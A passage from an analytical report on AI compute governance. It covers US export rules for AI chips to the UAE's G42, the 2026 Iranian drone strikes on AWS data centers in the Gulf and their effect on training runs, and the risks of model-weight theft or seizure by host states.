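The first approval for G42 was much smaller. BIS had already let American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle use advanced chips in the UAE, but had not approved any for Emirati companies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. That many GB300s would draw about 88 MW, including cooling.

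The approval was meant to speed up projects such as Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster on the campus that G42 is building for OpenAI. The other partners are Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025).

On 8 May 2026, the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the first chips had arrived. He also expected the first 200 MW of the campus to come online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). That much power could run about 79,000 GB300s, so G42's 35,000 would use less than half of it.

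A run on 79,000 GB300s would be nearly as large as our 100,000-chip example. But the campus is also supposed to run finished models for customers across the region, and Al Otaiba said it could serve about half the world's population. A verifier who saw a steady 200 MW load there couldn't assume the load came from training.

### The list in the July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which gets the most favorable treatment under US export rules. The UAE would now be treated like European countries, South Korea and India, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Until then, the UAE had shared a group with China and Yemen.

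The new group doesn't by itself let anyone in the UAE buy AI chips freely. Press coverage gave that impression, but the rule widens the exceptions and leaves the license requirements in place, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) points out. For advanced chips, the exceptions depend on a list of approved recipients in the rule itself, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

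| Recipient in the UAE | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license needed |
| G42 and Core42 | No license needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No license needed |
| MGX, an Emirati AI investment fund | License needed, but BIS intends to review applications favorably |
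| Others, including state-owned companies not on the list | License needed, unless BIS adds them to the list |

The rule's preamble and the regulation itself differ on what happens to G42 in April. According to the preamble, G42 and Core42 will have to apply for renewed approval if they haven't become US companies by then. But a note in the regulation ends their authorization then unless BIS announces otherwise, even if they have become US companies.

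The rule also does not define a US company. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become one, with mostly American owners. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep the status without restructuring.

The 2025 approval covered a fixed amount of computing power, but the July list has no cap. The list also governs only whether G42 can receive chips, so those that arrive before April can presumably keep running afterwards. This gives G42 a reason to get as many as it can before then, although Nvidia's supply and the pace of construction will limit the number.

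The approval also covers the company rather than a particular site. The rule leaves the address column blank for both G42 and Core42, so US officials would have to rely on export filings or on G42 to learn which site received the chips.

The rule is less clear about who may use the chips. All "end users" of a license-free shipment must be on the list, but that may or may not include a customer who rents the chips remotely. In November, BIS called such a customer a "remote end user." If it also counted these customers as end users here, it would have to approve every company that trained a model on G42's license-free chips, so it would know who they were.

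### What changed in November 2026

BIS was already enforcing a license requirement for chips going to the UAE before the November rule, which Holland & Knight describes as imposing a new one with an exception for preapproved companies. For the most powerful chips, BIS had relied on a worldwide requirement that it chose not to enforce in most countries. The November rule abolished that requirement, so BIS needed a specific one to keep controlling shipments to the UAE.

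The limit on renting to Chinese companies probably matters more. Even the approved companies must respect it, because the July list doesn't override the part of the regulations that now contains it. According to WilmerHale, the limit also has no exception for data centers run by American companies. G42 or Microsoft would therefore need a license to rent a Chinese company more than 12 million TPP in Abu Dhabi, or about 200 of the 35,000 GB300s.

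BIS also abolished a program that would have been unusually helpful for verification. From October 2024, data centers in the Middle East could apply to become "validated end users" and receive chips without individual licenses. They had to disclose their current and potential customers, report to the US government and accept its on-site inspections, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. The US government also limited how many chips each site could get. The July list has no such cap and does not provide for inspections of the companies on it.

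According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the suppliers' monthly reports apply to Malaysia and the four other countries singled out in November. The July rule created no equivalent for the UAE. BIS may therefore get more regular information about a Microsoft site in Johor than about one in Abu Dhabi.

### What the United States asked for in return

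G42 had to loosen its ties to China. It promised US lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and divest from Chinese companies, including Huawei, which makes its own AI chips. This cleared the way for Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. The promise covers only G42, and Park notes that the Emirati state funds ADIA and Mubadala still invest in China.

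The November 2025 approval also depended on what the Commerce Department called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The wider agreement between the two governments includes terms to keep the technology from reaching US adversaries. In a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, people familiar with the matter would not describe the specific conditions. Smith said Microsoft had faced "very strict conditions" for its own approvals.

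BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities against smuggling. The July rule lists the officer among the reasons to trust the UAE, rather than as a new condition. An officer stationed there can follow up on a suspicious shipment much more easily than an official in Washington. But the officer's job is to monitor trade in sensitive goods, and the rule doesn't mention checking what data centers compute.

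The UAE has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in AI, energy and manufacturing. Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) calls the AI partnership "a $1.4-trillion initiative", which confuses the investment pledge with the cost of the AI projects. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, separately promised that the company would match whatever it builds in the UAE in the United States. Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 MW and has leased another 20 MW in Minneapolis. Together they total 80 MW, well below the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, though G42 also has computers in California and Texas.

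### What US officials can see

G42 runs its licensed chips under a set of rules called the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). Khaleej Times describes the RTE as a "technology and compliance framework" that G42 pioneered, "approved under" guidelines from the Commerce Department and BIS. That wording leaves some doubt about whether BIS examined and approved the system itself. The newspaper later reported that the November 2025 approval was conditional on the RTE and that the UAE now has safeguards "under joint oversight with the US".

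These descriptions make the RTE sound strict but give very little detail about how it works. They leave out whether US officials can enter the buildings, see customer lists, read computer logs or get power data. G42 has to report to the US government, and because the negotiations focused partly on China, the reports probably cover where the chips are and who uses them.

A customer list would have identified Tencent in Sydney, whereas electricity data could not have. But the list wouldn't show how large a training run was unless G42 also reported how many chips each customer used and for how long.

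The abolished validated end user program gives some idea of what the US government wanted from data centers in 2024, including inspections. If the RTE includes similar inspections, US officials could check G42's reports on site. Otherwise, they depend on what G42 tells them and on their own intelligence gathering.

It is also unclear how much of the RTE still binds G42. In 2025 G42 had to accept the RTE to get a license. Since July it hasn't needed a license, and the new rule doesn't mention the RTE. G42 may still have to follow it under the 2025 approval or some other agreement, and it has good reason to comply because its status is up for renewal in April. But the US government has given up its easiest way to attach conditions to new shipments. Closer relations with Washington may have reduced the formal oversight of G42's data centers.

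### Saudi Arabia's revocable license

Humain, a Saudi AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, also received approval in November 2025, for the same amount of computing power and with similar requirements. In July 2026 the US government added the UAE to the regulations, while Humain kept a license that the government can revoke for a particular product or user. Park told EnterpriseAM that the license "may be ephemeral".

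She attributes the difference mainly to defense ties and compliance. The United States made the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024, a status it shares only with India, and BIS has its officer there. It isn't clear whether Humain has a similar arrangement with BIS. The two countries differ less clearly in their links to China. Humain has publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment, but Huawei's cloud service has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023.

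Humain's weaker legal position might make verification easier, because each new license gives BIS another chance to ask for power readings or a visit, and Humain has to agree if it wants the chips. BIS's next such chance with G42 is in April 2027. But revoking a license wouldn't switch off the chips already in place.

### Oversight without published power data

Suppose OpenAI trained a model on 79,000 GB300s in Abu Dhabi. The local utility would know how much power the site drew, but might never publish the figure. The US government could still get the number and type of chips from export records and ask OpenAI, an American company, what it was training. It could also demand the site's power readings from OpenAI, or from whichever American partner had them, and check them against the chip count.

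That would be more than most EU governments can learn about a data center in another member state, because the figures for individual sites in the EU's database are confidential. So a country with no disclosure rule can still be quite transparent to the government that controls its chip supply.

This works only if several conditions hold. The site must use chips that the US government controls, which for now it almost certainly would. Nvidia dominates the UAE's purchases, and chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals. Al Otaiba said the UAE was "not hedging" on American technology. If an Emirati company that had made no promises about China bought Huawei's chips, its site would not be covered by the arrangement.

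The known US conditions are meant to keep chips and computing power away from China, and they don't limit how large a model OpenAI or G42 may train. Egan wanted frontier training to stay in the United States and its closest allies, with safeguards to keep the Gulf states from overtaking the American lead in AI computing. The July rule has no such safeguard. To enforce a limit on training runs, the US government would also need data on how approved companies use their chips, including American companies it has little reason to suspect of smuggling.

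### A private arrangement between two governments

Even if US officials could see everything in Abu Dhabi, the other members of a monitoring coalition would learn only what Washington chose to share. They would also have to trust the US government to report on its own industry, since eight of the ten companies on the July list are American. China would hardly accept such reports as proof that OpenAI was respecting a limit. The UAE's new status also doesn't rest on multilateral commitments. The rule's table lists the country in group A:5 but in none of the four columns for members of international export control regimes.

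The UAE also won its access partly as a reward. It had carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles, according to the Hindustan Times. Emirati officials then lobbied the White House directly for the change in status. The rule praises the UAE's "key role" in the American operation against Iran. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that being a good partner in the war doesn't show that the UAE can keep a data center secure.

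Critics also see a conflict of interest. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had recently started. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. At a congressional hearing in July 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said it smelled like "an illegal pay-to-play scheme". Democratic lawmakers said they would investigate if they won control of Congress in the November midterm elections.

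The White House denies any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official whose unit oversees export controls, said he had not discussed the UAE's chips with the Trump family or World Liberty executives. The published evidence doesn't show that the investment influenced the decision. The UAE had been lobbying for chips since the Biden administration, and its part in the war is a plausible reason for the timing.

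Oversight that depends on such a relationship is fragile even if nobody did anything improper. BIS issued the July rule without public comment or a delayed effective date, because export rules are exempt from those requirements. A later administration could tighten the terms just as fast, or relax them again in exchange for something unrelated to AI. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute doubts that a Democratic Congress would reverse the policy completely, since American cloud companies and the Gulf states now depend on each other.

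The United States could make the arrangement more useful to others by requiring G42 to send a coalition its chip counts and monthly power readings. This would be a fairly modest request, since G42 already reports to Washington. G42's renewal in April 2027 would be a good time to ask, because the company will want something in return.

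## The attacks on Gulf data centers in 2026

The UAE earned its new export status partly through its role in the war against Iran, and the same war damaged data centers on its territory. After the United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces. Within three days, Iranian drones had damaged two facilities in the UAE and one in Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reports that Reuters called the UAE strike the first known case of military action disrupting a major US technology company's data center.

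The AWS facilities ran cloud services for banks and other customers, and AWS didn't mention any large training run there in its notices. The attacks are still the best available evidence of how a war could affect such a run.

### What AWS reported

AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones of one or more data centers, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The UAE region has three zones. In its status log, AWS (2026) reported that "objects" hit a data center in one of them on the afternoon of 1 March, "creating sparks and fire." Firefighters cut the power, including the generators. The next morning, a second UAE zone and one in Bahrain also lost power.

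AWS then confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that another drone had struck near one of its facilities in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and in some cases the water used to fight the fires did further damage.

Losing the second UAE zone did much more harm than losing the first. AWS's main storage service can survive the complete loss of one zone, and it had kept working normally on 1 March. With two zones down, customers often couldn't save or retrieve data, and for a time they couldn't start new servers anywhere in the region. AWS's estimates of how long the repairs in the UAE would take kept growing:

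| Date in 2026 | AWS's estimate for the UAE |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours |
| 2 March | At least a day |
| 30 April | Several months |
| 15 September | No date, but an update "in the coming months" |

On 15 September AWS also announced that it could not restore access to data that customers had kept only in the first UAE zone. The loss was wider in Bahrain, where a second zone failed in April and AWS could not recover anything that customers had kept only in that region. Most customers had moved their work elsewhere by then. In mid-November, more than eight months after the first strike, AWS still listed both disruptions as open.

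Some other accounts are misleading about the timing. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of AWS's notices, marks the Bahrain disruption as resolved on 21 April, but nine days later AWS described the whole region as unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* presents the advice to leave as new in September, although AWS had been giving it since early March. Tom's Hardware also mentions a later cruise missile strike in Bahrain, after which Iranian state media claimed the data center had been "destroyed", but AWS's notices don't mention missiles.

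Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it struck the Bahrain site because the site "played a key role in providing intelligence to the US military", EnterpriseAM reports. In late March, the Guard publicly named 18 companies as potential targets, including American technology giants and G42, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). A developer that moves a training run to the Gulf therefore can't assume that the run's civilian purpose will protect it, especially if the run shares a building with customers Iran considers hostile.

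### What an interruption does to a training run

During training, the state of the model is in the chips' memory, and a power cut erases it. Developers therefore save copies at regular intervals, called checkpoints, which contain the model weights and whatever else the program needs to continue. After an interruption, the run restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats the work done after that checkpoint was saved.

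Suppose the run on 100,000 GB300s from the first section saves a copy every hour and sends one abroad every day. Both intervals are assumptions. On day 60 of 90, something goes wrong:

| What happens on day 60 | Most work lost | Electricity used for that work |
|---|---|---|
| The power fails, but the saved copies survive | 1 hour | 230 MWh |
| The site burns down, and a daily copy is abroad | 1 day | 5.5 GWh |
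| The site burns down with the only copies | 60 days | 331 GWh |

In an ordinary power failure, the developer would lose half an hour of work on average, and even a full hour is less than 0.05% of the run. If it lost the site and all the copies, it would lose two thirds of the run.

The developer can avoid that loss fairly cheaply. A checkpoint is bigger than the finished model, because it also includes running averages that guide the training. For a model with a trillion weights, 14 terabytes is a reasonable assumption:

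- 14 TB × 8 = 112,000 gigabits
- 112,000 gigabits ÷ 100 gigabits per second = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

With a connection that fast, the developer could even send every hourly copy abroad. The destination matters because the damage in Bahrain spread to more than one zone, so a second copy in another building nearby might have been lost with the first.

Replacing the chips is much harder. Most AWS customers could restart in another region because they needed only a small share of that region's servers. A developer with a saved copy of a frontier model would need another 100,000 available AI chips and about 230 MW to run them. If finding them took eight months, the model could be out of date before it was finished. By the estimate cited earlier, better training methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, so after eight months a rival could get the same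 result with about half the computing.

If the run resumed in another country, its electricity use would be split between two national grids, with 331 GWh used at the first site and 166 GWh at the second. A verifier who saw only the second meter would think the run was a third of its real size.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling systems, transformers or generators. The chips and the saved copies of the model might survive such an attack, but the training run would have to wait for repairs.

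### Iran's map of Stargate UAE

In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE, G42's 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi, was also a potential target. The video included a map of the supposed location with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not public at the time, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and had come under attack.

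Reuters doesn't explain how Iran found the site. Iran can't have used meter readings from working chips, because the first 200 MW were not due to come online until later in the year. An application for a grid connection could have revealed the site, but so could satellite images, contractors or an informant. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and geopolitics at the Carnegie Endowment, told EnterpriseAM that data centers are "big, sprawling industrial structures" and are "on Google Maps."

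Iranian intelligence located a large AI site in the UAE even though no rule made its operator disclose power use. That is reassuring about countries without such rules, but it was not a hard test. The UAE had already announced the project, its size and its city, so Iran knew what to look for. A holdout state could build a site without announcing it, and a verifier would then have to find the site and estimate its capacity.

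The video showed only the site's location, not the number of chips or who would use them. The 1 GW figure came from the project's own announcements.

The attacks have made companies more secretive about locations. Cormac Watters, an Oracle executive, said his company had added a couple of data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia in the previous six months but was "reluctant to explain where they all are", according to The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026). A Gulf government could now cite the risk of attack as a reason for refusing to publish power figures for individual sites. It could still share the figures confidentially with a monitoring coalition, which can use them without publishing the sites' locations.

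### The revised campus plan

In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing six people familiar with the matter, that the UAE was revising its plans for the 5 GW campus. Four of them said the single 26-square-kilometer site would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Stargate UAE, the first phase, should go ahead at its current site, with some changes to protect it from air attacks.

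Officials are considering putting some of the other facilities underground. Those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, so these would be in the northern and northeastern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. The redesign also includes interceptors against drones and missiles, jamming equipment, extra backup power and cooling, and probably blast-resistant concrete.

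G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned, and that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. This is consistent with Reuters' sources, who also expect the first phase to continue. Reuters could not find out how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and schedules.

It is also uncertain how much AI training will happen there. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the campus, had not signed a lease. Construction across the Gulf has mostly continued, but Tahir Gok, an infrastructure consultant, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about investing further. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament made another threat, warning governments and companies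 in the region to give "no finance, equity, land, and energy" to AI companies that help Iran's enemies.

### How well protection works

The cheaper defenses are nets that catch drones and jammers that throw them off course. Interceptors and underground construction cost much more, and advanced security can add up to 5% to the cost of building a site. Even an underground data center needs a transmission line, which a drone can hit. Brookings doubts that these defenses would reliably stop a long campaign with swarms of cheap drones, or attacks on the power infrastructure a site depends on.

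Spreading the campus out probably helps more, because one successful strike would destroy a smaller share of the chips. But a training run across several sites can be slower than one at a single site.

The slowdown could be modest within the UAE. Fujairah is roughly 200 km from Abu Dhabi, so a signal takes about 2 milliseconds to make the round trip through glass fiber. In the earlier example with 400 exchanges per training step, the chips would wait 0.8 seconds in each ten-second step, compared with 32 seconds between Ekibastuz and Frankfurt. The connection would also need enough capacity for all that data, which may be harder to achieve.

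### Measuring dispersed and buried sites

Dispersal alone wouldn't make the sites hard to detect. If the UAE divided the remaining 4 GW among twenty sites, each would draw 200 MW, twenty times the size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider mostly detectable. But a single training run could use several sites, so a verifier would have to find all of them and learn which ones worked together. Missing two would leave 400 MW uncounted, more than enough for a run on 100,000 GB300s.

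Burying a data center hides the building, which analysts would otherwise measure on satellite images. Before the war, a data center inside a mountain would have raised questions about what its owner was hiding, but the owner can now cite drone attacks as the reason for building there. An analyst who estimated capacity from visible equipment would also overestimate it by counting spare cooling and backup generators that normally stand idle.

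Electricity data would lose much less of their value if data centers were buried or dispersed. Chips draw the same power underground as above ground, and a utility would have a connection agreement and a meter for each site. The national total would also be the same wherever the sites were. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Dispersal could not hide that much consumption. However, a single 230 MW run would use only a little over 1% of the UAE's current demand, so a verifier would still need the figures for each site.

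## Theft of model weights and seizure by the host state

When a developer trains a model abroad, an employee or a foreign intelligence service could copy the model weights without attacking the data center. Because the host state makes the law there, it could also order the data center to hand over data, take the chips, or wait until the developer can't easily leave and then raise its demands.

| Risk | Who could do it | What the developer loses | Can anyone undo it? |
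|---|---|---|---|
| Copying of the weights | Intelligence services, criminals, insiders | Exclusive possession of the model | No |
| Legal compulsion | The host state's courts, regulators and security agencies | Confidential data, or control over how the site runs | A court can cancel an order, but the state keeps what it has already seen |
| Seizure | The host government | Access to the chips and any work saved only there | Partly, if the government returns the hardware or pays for it |
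| Leverage | The host government or a state-owned utility | Money and freedom of action | Yes, but slowly, by moving out |

Copying is the hardest of these to notice, since the developer still has its model afterwards. It also lets the thief run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per 750 words.

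The danger grows during a training run, because a copy of the model is worth little on day 10 of 90 but nearly as good as the finished model by day 89. Once the developer has taken the model home and deleted everything at the site, no copy remains there to steal. If the developer also serves the model to customers from that site, a copy has to stay there and the danger continues.

Deleting files doesn't protect the developer's know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that people can learn some valuable techniques from a brief conversation or by looking at a screen. Local engineers who help with a run could take that knowledge to their next employer.

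### Which attackers each security level should stop

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers a system should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who don't choose a particular target |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their standard operations |
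| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations |

The levels are cumulative, and the upper ones assume some defenses will fail. An SL3 system needs two independent layers of security, an SL4 system four, and an SL5 system eight. RAND says only that one could "plausibly" claim an SL5 system would stop most top-priority operations, and in 2024 it considered SL5 "currently not possible".

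The experts RAND interviewed mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the upper levels, which are therefore informed but untested guesses. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

RAND's analysis also mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. But it warns that companies will have a "significantly harder time" in countries whose intelligence services act against organizations on their own soil. A developer that trains abroad has this problem if the host wants the model, because the host's police can enter the building and its immigration office decides who gets a visa. Locks and software that would provide SL4 security in the developer's home country could provide considerably less at the foreign site.

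### What SL5 would require, and where developers stand

The nonprofit SL5 Task Force, which includes security engineers from leading AI companies, wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. It published its first draft requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The draft is designed for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Even $1 billion is much less than the roughly $6.9 billion that 100,000 chips would cost.

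Under the draft, the weights would stay in an isolated part of a network, with no connection to the outside world. That part must be inside a single facility built to standards based on those for US rooms that hold secret intelligence. The hardware would also limit how much data can leave per second, so that even an intruder who got past every other defense could not copy the model quickly.

This limit conflicts with the advice to send backup copies abroad in case of an attack. The draft doesn't prescribe a speed, but suppose the limit is 10 megabits per second:

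- A 2-terabyte finished model: 16 million megabits ÷ 10 ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 19 days
- A 14-terabyte backup copy: 112 million megabits ÷ 10 ≈ 11.2 million seconds, or 130 days

A single backup would take longer than the ninety-day run. Thiergart and colleagues would require transfers above the limit to go on encrypted physical media, so someone would again have to carry drives across a border. They acknowledge that this rule might make it infeasible to split a training run across distant sites.

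Leading developers are far from this standard. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter analysis, puts them at roughly SL3 in 2026. It also describes a reported breach in April, in which unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. They could apparently query the model, which is much less serious than having its weights. But a foreign site would probably increase the risk from contractors, since the developer would depend on more of them.

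Outsiders can't easily check the SL3 estimate. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for instance, omits some details to avoid telling attackers too much about the company's current protections. Anthropic seems to think the industry needs more than SL3. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in the newsletter thezvi, the company's policy names SL4 in its recommendation for the industry.

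The US standards agency NIST published draft guidance for AI data centers in 2026, but it is voluntary and covers only the computing environment. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), NIST left the building, the power and cooling systems, and the personnel to a later project. At a foreign site, the host state has the most control over those parts.

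### When the host state gives the orders

A host state may be able to obtain model weights by legal order instead of theft. Brookings notes that governments may have legal powers to compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies' laws don't always match US interests. The data center's owner and its local staff must obey such orders regardless of their contract with the developer, and the law may forbid them to tell the developer.

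Apple's experience in Britain shows that even a friendly government can demand access to encrypted data. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British customers after, according to press reports, the government had secretly ordered it to provide access. Apple could respond by dropping one feature in one market, but a developer two months into a training run couldn't withdraw as easily.

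Seizure is more visible than theft, and the losses depend on who owns the chips. If Japan or Australia seized the chips that Tencent reportedly rents from Datasection, Datasection would lose the hardware, while Tencent would lose its unfinished work and perhaps its prepayments. A tenant would therefore lose less in a seizure than a company that builds its own site.

Host states could also gain leverage more gradually. Brookings worries that they could influence US technology and economic decisions if American companies came to depend on their data centers, because moving out would be so expensive. Without breaking any promise, a host could delay a permit, reconsider a tax exemption, or ask for a share of the computing power at a low price.

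The cost of idle chips gives some idea of how much influence the host state has. If $6.9 billion worth of chips lose their value evenly over four years, each idle day costs about $4.7 million, so a developer would put up with a lot to avoid a month without power. A tenant who needs the site for only one ninety-day run is in a stronger position, at least until the run starts.

### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

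In 2025 the Netherlands took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, within about a week. Nexperia belongs to Wingtech and makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that let him block or reverse the company's decisions. He said he was concerned that Europe could lose important technology and production. In early October a court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and put nearly all of the company's shares under independent management.

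The state didn't take ownership, and Nexperia could continue normal production. But China responded on 4 October by blocking exports from the company's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of its chips. Carmakers soon warned of shortages. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order, although the court's measures remained in force.

The case shows that law-abiding governments can also seize assets. The Netherlands has independent courts and a strong interest in foreign investment, yet its minister used a law that investors had hardly considered. His order was in force for fifty days, more than half the length of our ninety-day run.

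The analogy with Nexperia fails for a foreign developer that rents a data center. Nexperia had its headquarters, managers and legal identity in the Netherlands, so the minister could control the company through its own board. The developer might have none of these in the host state. Its managers, programmers and older models would be in its home country, and seizing the building would not give the host government control of them.

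The Dutch government wanted Nexperia to continue making the same products, while a host that seized an AI site might want the model itself. The developer could respond by cutting off access to its software and encryption keys, an option the owner of a seized factory doesn't really have. If the run had nearly finished, copies of the weights could already be in both countries, so returning the building would not make the developer the only holder of the weights again.

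China's response is probably the most useful part of the comparison. The Dutch government could control only the part of Nexperia's supply chain in its territory, and China held another part that customers needed. If a host state seized an AI site, the United States would be in a position similar to China's, since it controls the supply of new chips.

### What seized chips are worth

A host state that seized chips could keep using them over the supplier's objections. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches, so it presumably couldn't turn them off remotely. But the state would have to run them without replacement parts, software updates or help from Nvidia's engineers.

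Meta's experience with H100s gives a rough idea of how fast the chips would fail. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of them, the company counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. It attributed 148 to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' memory. If every one of those 220 faults had ruined a chip:

- 220 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 1.3% of the chips in 54 days
- 1.3% × 90 ÷ 54 ≈ 2.2% in ninety days, or 2,200 out of 100,000
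- 1.3% × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9% in a year

These rates are too high, because a restart fixes some faults. Even at these rates, a government that seized 100,000 chips would still have nearly 98,000 working after ninety days, enough for one very large training run. After three years, about three quarters would still work, but newer chips by then would do roughly four times as much work per watt.

Using the chips would be harder than seizing them. The government would need its own training program, data, and engineers who can run a large cluster, and the foreign staff who knew the site might leave. A host without a serious AI industry would get more from renting out or selling the chips, though resale would be risky because US export rules still apply to them.

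A host state's incentive to seize chips also depends on how many more it expects to receive. The planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would need about two million, so a government that seized 100,000 would endanger delivery of the other 95%. A state that expects no further deliveries has less to lose. Seizing 100,000 chips would suddenly give a holdout state a frontier-scale cluster, but verifiers metering the site would still see 230 MW.

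### Encrypted computation and trusted staff

The most promising defense against copying is confidential computing, which would let a developer use chips in a building someone else controls. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues describe, the chip receives encrypted data, decrypts it internally, and encrypts the results before sending them out. A built-in identity also lets the chip prove that it is genuine and running approved software.

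A developer could keep the encryption keys at home and release them only to chips that had passed this check. If the host seized the site, the developer would stop releasing keys. The decrypted weights in the chips' memory would disappear once the power went off, so the host would have the hardware but would be unable to read the files.

The available chips don't offer much protection. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend partly on the server's ordinary processor to isolate their memory. More importantly for a foreign site, Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial products are not designed to withstand physical attacks, and a host state that controls the building has unrestricted physical access. The missing hardware features take years to develop, so a developer can't add them after choosing a site.

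In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that encrypted computation was the right next step. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers what the field should work on. Encrypted computation ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights ranked eighth. The respondents evidently think both still need work.

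Encryption would also hide the computation from inspectors checking limits on AI training. They could confirm that the chips were there but not what the chips were doing, unless the developer agreed to let the hardware report certain facts. A power meter at the site boundary could still measure the chips' electricity use, which encryption doesn't hide.

A developer can also try to keep local people out by letting only its own staff enter the rooms with the chips. The SL5 draft would require the most thorough level of vetting for unescorted access and would not allow anyone to be there alone. Some of RAND's experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have authorized access to the weights, while others thought this limit unnecessary or unworkable.

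Such a rule would help against bribed technicians, but it has limits abroad. Staff need visas, and some will have families in the country. Firefighters, building inspectors and the utility's engineers also have to come in sometimes. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough without government help, and at a foreign site, the government that knows the most about them might be the one the developer is worried about.

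### Promises, tribunals and insurance

The host government could agree not to search a data center, demand its data or confiscate its equipment, in exchange for chips or military protection from the developer's government. These promises work best when a violation would be obvious. The developer would notice a seizure within minutes, and its government could respond. They might never discover secret copying, so a promise not to spy is worth much less.

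If the host breaks its promise, an investment treaty may let the developer take the host to international arbitration. A tribunal can award compensation, but the case usually takes years, and collecting the money can take longer. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague awarded former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion from Russia. Russia had still not paid when it lost its final appeal in the Dutch courts in October 2025, by which time any AI model from 2014 would have been obsolete.

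Political-risk insurance pays faster, and it typically covers confiscation and political violence. The World Bank's insurer, MIGA, can cover up to 90% of an equity investment. However, AI projects can be too large to insure fully. The US government's development finance agency has offered up to $1 billion of such cover per project, about a seventh of the price of our 100,000 chips.

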